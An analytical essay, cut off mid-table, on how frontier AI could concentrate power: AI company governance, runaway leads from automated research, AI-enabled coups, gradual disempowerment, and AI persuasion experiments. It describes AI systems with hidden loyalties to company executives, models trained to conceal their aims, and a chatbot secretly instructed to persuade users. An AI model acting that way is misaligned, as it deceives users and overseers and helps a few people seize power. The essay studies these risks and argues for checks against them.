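Some hope that going public will disperse control by adding many owners and forcing a company to disclose more. The argument about disclosure is good. Aprill complained that it is hard to know how well these companies are governed because they have to publish so little, and Anthropic disclosed much about its governance in its S-1 that outsiders had been guessing at.

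A listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its purposes. Under Delaware law, shareholders need 2% of a private company's shares to bring such a case, which would cost about $28 billion at Anthropic's offer price, but $2 million of stock is enough if the company is listed. However, courts give directors a lot of latitude in striking the balance, and members of the public who own no shares cannot sue on these grounds.

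The case that voting power is dispersed is much weaker. Anthropic warned share buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

Investors have little reason to insist on better terms. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of American offerings in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous 45 years. The figures also show that technology companies with multiple share classes have outperformed those without. Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for AI in October, according to KSL, and Zuckerberg would keep his voting majority because his shares carry ten votes each.

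Outside shareholders may soon have even less of a voice. The Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in September to scrap the federal rule that lets them put non-binding proposals on the ballot at annual meetings. The Corporation Law Council's *White Paper and Discussion Draft* (2026) suggests replacing it with a Delaware law that would allow at most three such proposals a year at the largest companies, with priority for those whose backers own the most stock.

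The opposing view is that going public commits a company to profit and growth while its founders stay in control. Anthropic's founders plainly do stay in control, subject to the trust. It is less obvious that going public commits the company to profit and growth, because founders who cannot lose a vote are free to disappoint shareholders. That freedom could protect a safety decision that reduces profit, but it could also protect a founder who had stopped caring about safety.

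Pressure to grow comes more from contracts than from shareholders' votes. Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. The company kept about $117 billion from the offering and, by Mowshowitz's count, also had $131 billion on hand. Together these sums would cover little more than a quarter of the commitments, so the rest will have to come from sales or new financing.

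Some of Anthropic's financing is tied to growth. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, offers to finance Anthropic's chip rent at 9% compound interest. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. As Zinner cautions, there is no evidence so far that a supplier has used its contractual rights to pressure the company. But a trustee who wanted to delay a model would have to consider these bills, regardless of who controlled the votes.

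The best test of public-interest control would be a decision that costs the company a lot of money. If Anthropic's trust-appointed directors or OpenAI's safety committee blocked a profitable release and still held their positions a year later, that would be good evidence that the control works. If the company reversed the decision after staff or financiers objected, or the people responsible were gone by the next round of appointments, it would resemble what happened at OpenAI in 2023. Smaller signs could come sooner, such as whether lenders relax a revenue target or withhold money when a developer slows down for safety, and whether shareholders sue to enforce the public purpose or only over lost profits. OpenAI's prospectus, when it appears, should also show whether new investors gained any say over the Foundation's right to replace the board.

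## Could one company pull too far ahead for rivals to check it?

If a company's board and trustees fail to restrain it, its competitors still might. Customers can switch to a rival, and a government can hire a rival to inspect the company's systems or defend against them. This works only while the rivals' AI is about as good. That could change quickly once AI does most AI research, because the first company to automate its research might get far ahead before the others could do the same.

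### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another and both improve at today's pace. The leader then automates its research and begins to progress ten times faster. Three months later, the follower reaches the point where the leader began to accelerate, but by then the leader has made thirty months' worth of progress at the old pace. The leader is still three months ahead in time, but its lead in capability is ten times as large.

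At that point the follower automates its research too. The gap then closes only if the follower is improving faster than the leader. The table shows the gap, measured in months of progress at today's pace, starting from the day the leader accelerates.

| After the follower accelerates | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both run at ten times today's pace | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The leader speeds up again to twenty times, and the follower does so three months later | 30 | 60 | 60 |
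| The leader falls back to today's pace, and the follower does so three months later | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| The follower copies the leader's discoveries and runs at fifteen times | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| The follower has fewer chips and runs at five times | 30 | 45 | 60 |

If the follower repeats the leader's path three months later, the gap always equals the progress the leader made in the last three months. The gap lasts as long as the leader keeps up its speed.

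Rivals who race to catch up shorten the leader's head start, but the same pressure pushes every developer to automate research sooner, which speeds up progress. If a lead shrinks from three months to six weeks while the pace of progress doubles, the gap in capability stays the same.

### From outpacing rivals to outmatching states

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates frontier models, thinks a company that pulled far enough ahead could outmatch governments as well as rivals. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. But Cotra argues that a company that is a few months ahead when AI becomes as good as people at AI research could soon have vastly more powerful systems than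 anyone else.

Cotra then argues that societies will need AI to find flaws in software, detect fraud and stop hostile drones, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If only one company's AI is good enough for this, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". The army and the police would depend on that company, and its AI might secretly be loyal to the chief executive. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

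Cotra says that all of this depends on how fast AI improves once it automates research. A company with a large lead would also need more than clever software to outmatch a state, because weapons require factories, materials and tests, which take time however quickly the weapons are designed. Defenders may also be able to defend themselves with worse AI if they have more of it or control the electricity supply. The argument that a company could outmatch a state is stronger for cyberattacks, because the company could act through existing computers and nobody else could fix a flaw that only its AI can find.

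### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Cotra did not work on. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

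METR mainly used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the yearly gain at about 15 points before October 2025 and 29 after. Three months of progress at Anthropic now adds about seven points instead of four, which makes a short lead more valuable, but far less than ten times as valuable.

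METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", with the stated aim of removing information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The race is therefore one reason for the secrecy, because facts that would show how far ahead a company is could also help its rivals catch up.

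A company's public statements are not a reliable measure of its progress. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had passed that mark, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

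OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own figures on how often AI agents finish research tasks unaided. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code for running models. People gave the agents these tasks, presumably often because they expected them to succeed, so the 46% is not a share of OpenAI's research as a whole.

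In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

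METR's report was the biggest single influence on these forecasts, so they don't independently confirm its finding. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. That suggests either progress has been startling or METR's estimate is too high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes the same evidence seriously but puts the chance of reaching the first milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

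None of this evidence measures one firm's lead over another. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, OpenAI counted tasks that its own agents finished, and the AI Futures Project forecast when AI from any company would first reach a milestone. METR found a smaller speed-up, of 1.4 times, when it included models from all developers. That difference doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic is pulling away, because Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models less to the tests. Measuring a lead would require testing several companies' best internal models at the same time, and nobody has published such a comparison.

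### Models that never leave the company

Comparisons of released models can miss much of a company's lead. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for four months before selling it, and an outside firm matches it three months after release. The outside firm seems to be three months behind but is seven months behind. If progress is twice as fast as before, those seven months bring as much progress as fourteen used to.

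Keeping a model internal also slows rivals, who cannot train their own systems on its answers. Customers cannot use the model, and a government may not know what it can do, while the developer can use it to build its next model. Chips are scarce, so a company has to choose between serving customers and doing research. As AI becomes more useful for research, a developer gives up more research progress when it uses its chips to serve customers.

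Outsiders know little about unreleased models, but the METR study shows that they matter. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise the old rate of progress. Including the internal models makes the acceleration hard to deny and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Developers also use AI more heavily than most customers could afford. According to Udinmwen, coding-agent bills for OpenAI's top researchers reached $23,000 a day.

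Models that developers use internally but don't release widen the gap between developers and everyone else more reliably than the gap between two developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each have an unreleased model of similar strength. The three would then still check one another, but governments and smaller firms would fall behind. The companies have a reason to release their models because they compete for customers, but fear of misuse is a reason to restrict access. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally.

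### What could keep rivals close

Computing power may stop the leader from ever running ten times faster. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so AI that makes them ten times more productive does not produce ten times the progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much this matters. AI improves through larger training runs and better algorithms. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

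algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power)

With computing power fixed, labour has to increase four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because good ideas also become harder to find. That is close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic staff report informally. By the same formula, making algorithms improve ten times as fast would take a hundred times as much labour.

Even this may overstate what extra labour can do, because the formula lets labour make up for any shortage of computers. In a note on how much faster coding speeds up research, METR (2026) also considered a more general formula, in which one input may be a poor substitute for another. In that case progress can hit a ceiling. For example, if progress were the harmonic mean of labour and computing power, 2LK/(L + K), then starting from L = K = 1, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could only double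 it. Cotra's two- to threefold estimate for algorithms is at or above that ceiling, so if METR's measurements are right, the real ceiling is probably higher. It is unclear how much higher, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

A chip shortage can help the leader rather than the follower, because a leader with better products can earn more, buy more chips and improve faster still. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If that difference lasted, Anthropic could eventually outbid OpenAI for computing power. But Google and Amazon can pay for chips with money from their other businesses, and a follower with many more chips than the leader could overtake it.

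Diminishing returns would help rivals more clearly, because the leader would reach them first. Suppose the next improvement is twice as hard to find as the last. If the improved AI does research three times as fast, the next step takes a third less time and progress speeds up. If it does research only one and a half times as fast, the next step takes a third longer and the follower gains ground. According to Mowshowitz, METR has found no strong diminishing returns so far. That is weak evidence about what would happen if research ran ten times faster, since the available ideas might run out much sooner.

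Imitation has kept AI companies close to one another so far. OpenAI had a clear lead with GPT-4 in 2023 but had lost it by the end of 2024. Progress has also sped up before without leaving one company far ahead. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that even the announcement of o1, with one graph of the model's performance, made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese developer DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training methods.

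Rivals would have to copy discoveries much faster to match the pace of automated research. A rival that took six months to reproduce a discovery could keep up at today's pace, but a leader running ten times faster would make five years' worth of progress in those six months. The rival could use its own AI to copy faster, though, and finding out that something works is often easier than discovering it.

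Employees who change companies also spread knowledge. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and xAI recruited its founding team from OpenAI, DeepMind and other labs. Knowledge could stop spreading this way when it matters most, because if AI did most of the research, few people would understand the latest methods well enough to take them to a competitor.

Theft could also help a rival catch up. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a company soon trained an AI that replaces human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. Stealing the model would briefly close the gap, but the thief would need enough chips to keep it closed. Theft would also be an odd check on a private company, because it would give the technology to a foreign government that the public can't hold to account.

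### Could one company outgrow the world economy?

A company or country might also become dominant just by growing faster than everyone else. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined this possibility for countries and then for a single company.

Under ordinary growth, an economy twice the size of another stays twice the size if both grow at the same rate. But AI and robots could turn output into more workers, who produce still more output. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

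Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting size, t is time and k sets how strongly size raises growth. If an economy of size 2 grows at first by 10% a year, an economy of size 1 grows by 5%. Even without a war or broken treaty, the larger one is three times the size of the smaller after five years and eleven times after nine.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade grow together as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the rest of the world could outgrow it. To avoid that, it would first have to produce more than half. Forethought thinks the country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Cutting off trade would also be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs, especially advanced chips. But if economies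 were doubling every year or faster, a leader might accept a short slump in exchange for lasting dominance.

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that technology would spread. American AI would be most valuable when combined with foreign workers, factories and raw materials, so American companies would want to sell it abroad. German factories might then build the new robots, and German engineers could take them apart to learn how they work. If several AI companies competed for the business, much of the profit might go to the factory owners, whereas a single AI company could charge monopoly prices. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A group that had taken over the government or an alliance trying to exclude its rivals might make that effort.

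A single company could coordinate such an effort more easily than a country, but would start much smaller. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating research and then buying up most of the chips. It would then need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital (factories, machines and buildings) before anyone broke the monopoly. Forethought puts the rest of the world's stock at about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of machinery and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months.

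The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Forethought first estimated that doubling would take about a year in the period just after AI matches human abilities. At that rate, $1 trillion would become only $1.7 trillion in nine months, and overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years. Forethought later judged faster doubling more plausible, because an intelligence explosion in software might give the company far better designers before it began building. It still thinks the company is unlikely to overtake the rest of the world. Factories on that scale would be visible long before they were finished, and a government would have strong reasons to intervene because they could also make weapons.

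## How could control of AI turn into control of a country?

A government that objects to a company's factories can send inspectors, then police and finally soldiers. The company has no such power, however good its AI is. To control a country, the people who control the AI would have to take over the state's own forces, make the government depend on them for money, or shape what voters and officials believe. A president who commanded a company's AI could use the same routes, and would start with much more control of the state.

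### Taking power without followers

Even dictators have always needed soldiers to obey orders, officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the electricity running, and any of these people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could do these people's jobs, so a small group would no longer need their cooperation. They mean AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can also control robots. This was far beyond existing systems when they wrote, but they noted that many researchers thought it plausible within ten years.

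The possibility that someone will refuse can give substantial protection against illegal orders. If an order requires 100 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing in a way that stops or exposes it, the chance that at least one does so is 87%. That figure is too high for real soldiers and officials, because they influence one another. If copies of one AI model replaced the 100 people, the copies would probably all make the same choice, so the chance would stay near 2%. But this uniformity could also protect against illegal orders, because if a model reliably refused them, every copy would refuse.

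More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are very rare in mature democracies. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson attributes this largely to soldiers. American troops strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to do the same, so they would be unlikely to help a president stage a coup. Democracies have been less reliable at stopping elected leaders who remove the checks on their own power one at a time. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

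Forethought identifies three risk factors that advanced AI would add. One is AI that openly answers to an institution's leader. Today, a human operator is responsible for making sure the instructions that military AI follows are legal. If AI replaced the operator too, nobody would check their legality unless the designers had built a check into the system. A president could argue that military robots should simply obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks this would violate the spirit of the US Constitution but is not confident that the text rules it out, since it was not written with robot armies in mind.

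AI could also have a hidden loyalty. It would seem to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims, though in 2025 the deception was crude and easy to discover. Hidden loyalties matter most when a company is trying to take control, because its executives have no legal authority to command soldiers.

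The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, when a few people can use much more powerful AI than anyone else. They might work for a company far ahead of its rivals, or be executives and officials exempt from the restrictions on everyone else in the company. If AI had replaced most of the company's researchers, few other people would know what its best models could do. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because outside auditors would have to inspect a system using weaker AI than the company used to build it.

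For control of AI to turn into control of a country, AI must first become good enough to replace the people a government relies on. The state must then give AI those people's work, including control of some weapons. The AI must obey one person or a small group, who must decide to use it unlawfully, and everyone else must fail to stop them.

The handover of weapons looks like the weakest step. Plenty of people want more power, and AI is improving quickly, but many officials, officers and legislators would have a chance to block the arming of a system that one person can command. Forethought replies that a coup would not require a fully automated army, since a few battalions have been enough when the rest of the army stood aside. It also considers a company secretly building its own force, which would make a handover unnecessary. That would take an enormous lead in AI and very fast manufacturing,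 both of which are doubtful.

Companies have rarely staged coups. An American fruit company once arranged one in a much poorer country, but Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has tried to seize power with its own weapons. Arms manufacturers need soldiers to operate their weapons, and an army buys from several manufacturers. Autonomous weapons would make the soldiers unnecessary, and a monopoly on frontier AI could leave the army with one supplier.

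### How racing changes the risk of a coup

Racing affects each risk factor differently:

| Risk factor | How racing makes it worse | How racing makes it better |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys a leader | Fear of a rival country leads to rushed military use with weak legal safeguards | Hardly at all, since a president could command every supplier's AI |
| Hidden loyalties | Developers have less time for audits and more reason to keep their methods secret | An army can buy from several suppliers and use one company's AI to inspect another's |
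| Exclusive access | Rising costs and automated research may leave fewer developers at the frontier | Close competitors have similar AI, and they need to sell it |

Competition among companies therefore gives some protection against a coup by a company, as long as several of them remain close in AI capability, but competition among countries mainly adds to the danger from presidents and generals. Forethought expects that in a crisis people would dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative, while the risk of losing a war would seem immediate.

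The United States is already speeding up its military use of AI. In June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president had told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. In the autumn, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, officials issued a memo with near-term deadlines for setting it up, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Meanwhile, a congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon's AI projects don't always closely follow its guidelines for responsible AI, as Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

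Other parts of the government are pushing back. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI might select targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). But rules will be hard to enforce while people disagree about what they cover. Tan complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

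These events support Forethought's prediction that rivalry would speed up military adoption. They are much weaker evidence that an army will let AI replace the people who can refuse an order, because officers still decide whether to launch a drone that chooses its own target.

### When a government no longer needs its people's taxes

Citizens could also lose control of their country without anyone breaking the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that elections are only part of what makes governments serve their people. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. That need gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights, and it restrains even dictatorships to some degree. Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI did most of this work, elections might continue but matter less and less.

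*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a government's reliance on AI companies for revenue to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler who can fund the government with oil gains little from educating the population. Drago and Laine fear that governments funded by AI companies would also have little incentive to invest in their people, and that the companies would have little incentive either, since they would no longer need workers.

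The argument has four steps. AI replaces most paid work, so income moves from workers to the owners of AI and other capital. Governments then collect most of their revenue from those owners. Officials therefore have less reason to invest in ordinary people and more reason to please the companies. Finally, people lose the political power to object.

Kulveit and colleagues say labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century. Suppose, for illustration, that a government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. From every $100 of national income, it collects $18 from workers and $6 from owners. If automation cut labour's share to 20%, the government would collect $6 from workers and $12 from owners, so workers would provide a third of its revenue instead of three quarters. Total revenue would also fall from $24 to $18, unless the economy grew by a third or the government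 raised its tax on profits to 22.5%.

If the government can then make the companies pay, it will have plenty of money and will need its citizens less. Otherwise, it will be short of money and the companies will have even more influence over it.

Governments are still a long way from this. All corporate taxes together made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when rich countries' budgets start to resemble these.

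Norway shows that such revenue doesn't have to ruin a country. It has one of the highest living standards in the world and has saved more than $1.7 trillion of its oil money, over $300,000 per person. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. On that evidence, the countries that lead in AI have a better chance of avoiding this decline than most oil states had, provided their institutions are still sound when the money arrives.

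Oil states without democracy have also turned out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to threats of revolt, which push rulers to spend on the public. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones. They also point out that oil, unlike AI, eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy.

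AI also differs from oil in ways that weaken the comparison. An oil field keeps much of its value whatever neighbouring producers do, but a model loses its value within months if a rival releases a better one. Strong competition would leave more of the gains with AI companies' customers, but those would mostly be other businesses, so the money would still go to owners rather than workers. Governments also usually own their oil. A government that relied on a few private AI companies for its revenue would be in a weaker position than the Saudi monarchy, which would give those companies more power over it.

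The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from losing economic value to losing political power. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend enormous sums on their pensions and health care, in large part because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a government can support pensioners because it still relies on everyone else, and that no democracy has ever had an electorate it didn't need. That is true, but it also means that nobody has evidence of what a democracy would do if it didn't need its voters.

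The transition may not be smooth either. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment might well interrupt it, since people losing their jobs could still vote.

Racing makes such an interruption less likely. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and countries that keep people in charge to lose out to those that don't, so even a government that disliked the trend might feel it had to join in. They also doubt that AI's owners would necessarily end up in control. If AI systems made decisions too quickly and in too much detail for anyone to oversee, the owners could lose their influence along with everyone else.

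### Changing people's minds

A company whose chatbot talks to millions of people might not need soldiers or tax money to control a country if it could change what those people believe. Its AI would have to be persuasive, the conversations would have to cover the right subjects, and the changes of opinion would have to last until people voted or made some other decision. The company would also have to avoid a backlash.

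AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

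| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Additional points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

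AI also persuaded people to give more money. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign could avoid this by talking to people just before they vote, but they would have to agree to talk.

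*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. The researchers built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of that group had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

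Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

The two studies' results differ because Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much a persuasive conversation changes people's minds once it has begun, while Velez and colleagues measured how much a chatbot changes minds when it has to wait for a chance to persuade. Velez and colleagues also tested an open conversation, which worked very well, so their findings don't contradict the earlier result.

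Their figures also show why the covert version had so little effect. The secret instructions increased the share of people who received at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. If those people had been persuaded as much as people in the open conversation were, the average effect would have been about half the open conversation's 0.36, or 0.18. The actual effect was only a fifth of that, so the weakness of the message mattered even more than how few people received it. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one. People whose conversations offered more openings for the subject received more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

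A company could tell its chatbot to persuade more aggressively, but more people would notice. Even with the study's restrained instructions, participants were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or continue using it. In May 2025, users quickly noticed when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. Customers can leave for a competitor, and outside auditors can compare a chatbot's answers over time.

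The experiment may still understate what a determined company could do. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, although training a model to persuade can make it more effective. They also studied a single issue for two months. A chatbot that leaned slightly in one direction on everything for years might have more influence, though auditors would have more evidence to find. And an effect of 1 point, if real, could decide a close election.

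Getting people into the right conversation is therefore the weakest step. Elections and voting made up only about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote about 0.01%. Competition also makes it hard for one company to dominate political persuasion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive, but each party could use AI to argue its side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers would still have influence if they decided which positions their models would argue for.

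Officials may be easier to influence than voters. A minister who uses AI to summarise reports and compare policies discusses politics with it all day, which gives it constant opportunities to influence their decisions. 80,000 Hours worries that such advice could favour the company that built the system, either by design or because nobody checked for bias. Neither experiment tested this. The company would have to influence far fewer people than in an election, and it would only need to change which options looked practical to them, not their values.

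### Who would resist?

A coup gives its opponents something definite to oppose. Courts can declare it illegal, officers can refuse to take part, and rival companies can offer their AI to the other side. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because widespread discontent had left the country unable to function. AI might eventually replace the people whose cooperation that government lacked, but a small group would have to automate a great deal before it could rule without the rest of society's cooperation. 80,000 Hours notes that seizing one institution is only a step towards extreme power concentration, because no single institution makes all the important decisions today.

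Economic dependence is harder to resist because it happens through many small and mostly sensible decisions. People are unlikely to protest against a tax break for data centres or a contract to automate a benefits office. Voters would have years to react, but if AI made society change ten times as fast, a four-year term would contain forty years' worth of change. 80,000 Hours warns that elections might then be too infrequent to have much influence.

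AI could also help people resist anyone trying to take control of a country. A legislator with a small staff could use it to examine every defence contract, and a newspaper could search thousands of pages of company filings. Citizens could use it to work out what they agree on and tell their representatives. For the reason Cotra gives, people keeping watch in this way would need AI about as good as that of the people they are watching, preferably from a different supplier.

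Powerful AI may also never get control of enough force to take over a country. A president who worried that the AI might turn on its owner would hesitate to give it an army. Generals also have reason for caution, because a president with an obedient robot army would not need them. But Davidson points out that a leader could wrongly believe the AI was safe, and the Pentagon's current hurry makes a complete refusal to automate unlikely. Armies are more likely to automate some tasks and keep people in charge of others. How much this protects against a takeover depends on whether those people can still refuse orders.

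Resistance will be weaker if several of these things happen together. A government that gets much of its revenue from three AI companies will be reluctant to break them up, and if its officials also rely on those companies for advice, they may be slow to see a reason to do so. Resistance would then depend more on the companies' rivals and the president's opponents. But if the president and the largest companies were on the same side, it would depend on courts, legislators, state governments and voters.

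## Do governments check the AI companies or join them?

In 2026 the US government barred one frontier developer from military work, forced it to withdraw its two best models, and then announced a pact that relies on it and five other companies to supervise themselves. These events are the best evidence so far on whether officials restrain AI companies, and that evidence is mixed.

### Four relations and how to recognise them

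A government that isn't simply regulating AI companies may be entangled with them in several ways:

| Relation | What happens | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Companies get their regulator to serve their interests | Officials drop or weaken a rule after companies ask, without answering the reasons for it |
| Favouritism | The government helps companies it has chosen | Companies in the same position get different treatment, and no published standard explains why |
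| Coercion | The government makes a company do what it would otherwise refuse | Officials threaten much more than taking their business elsewhere |
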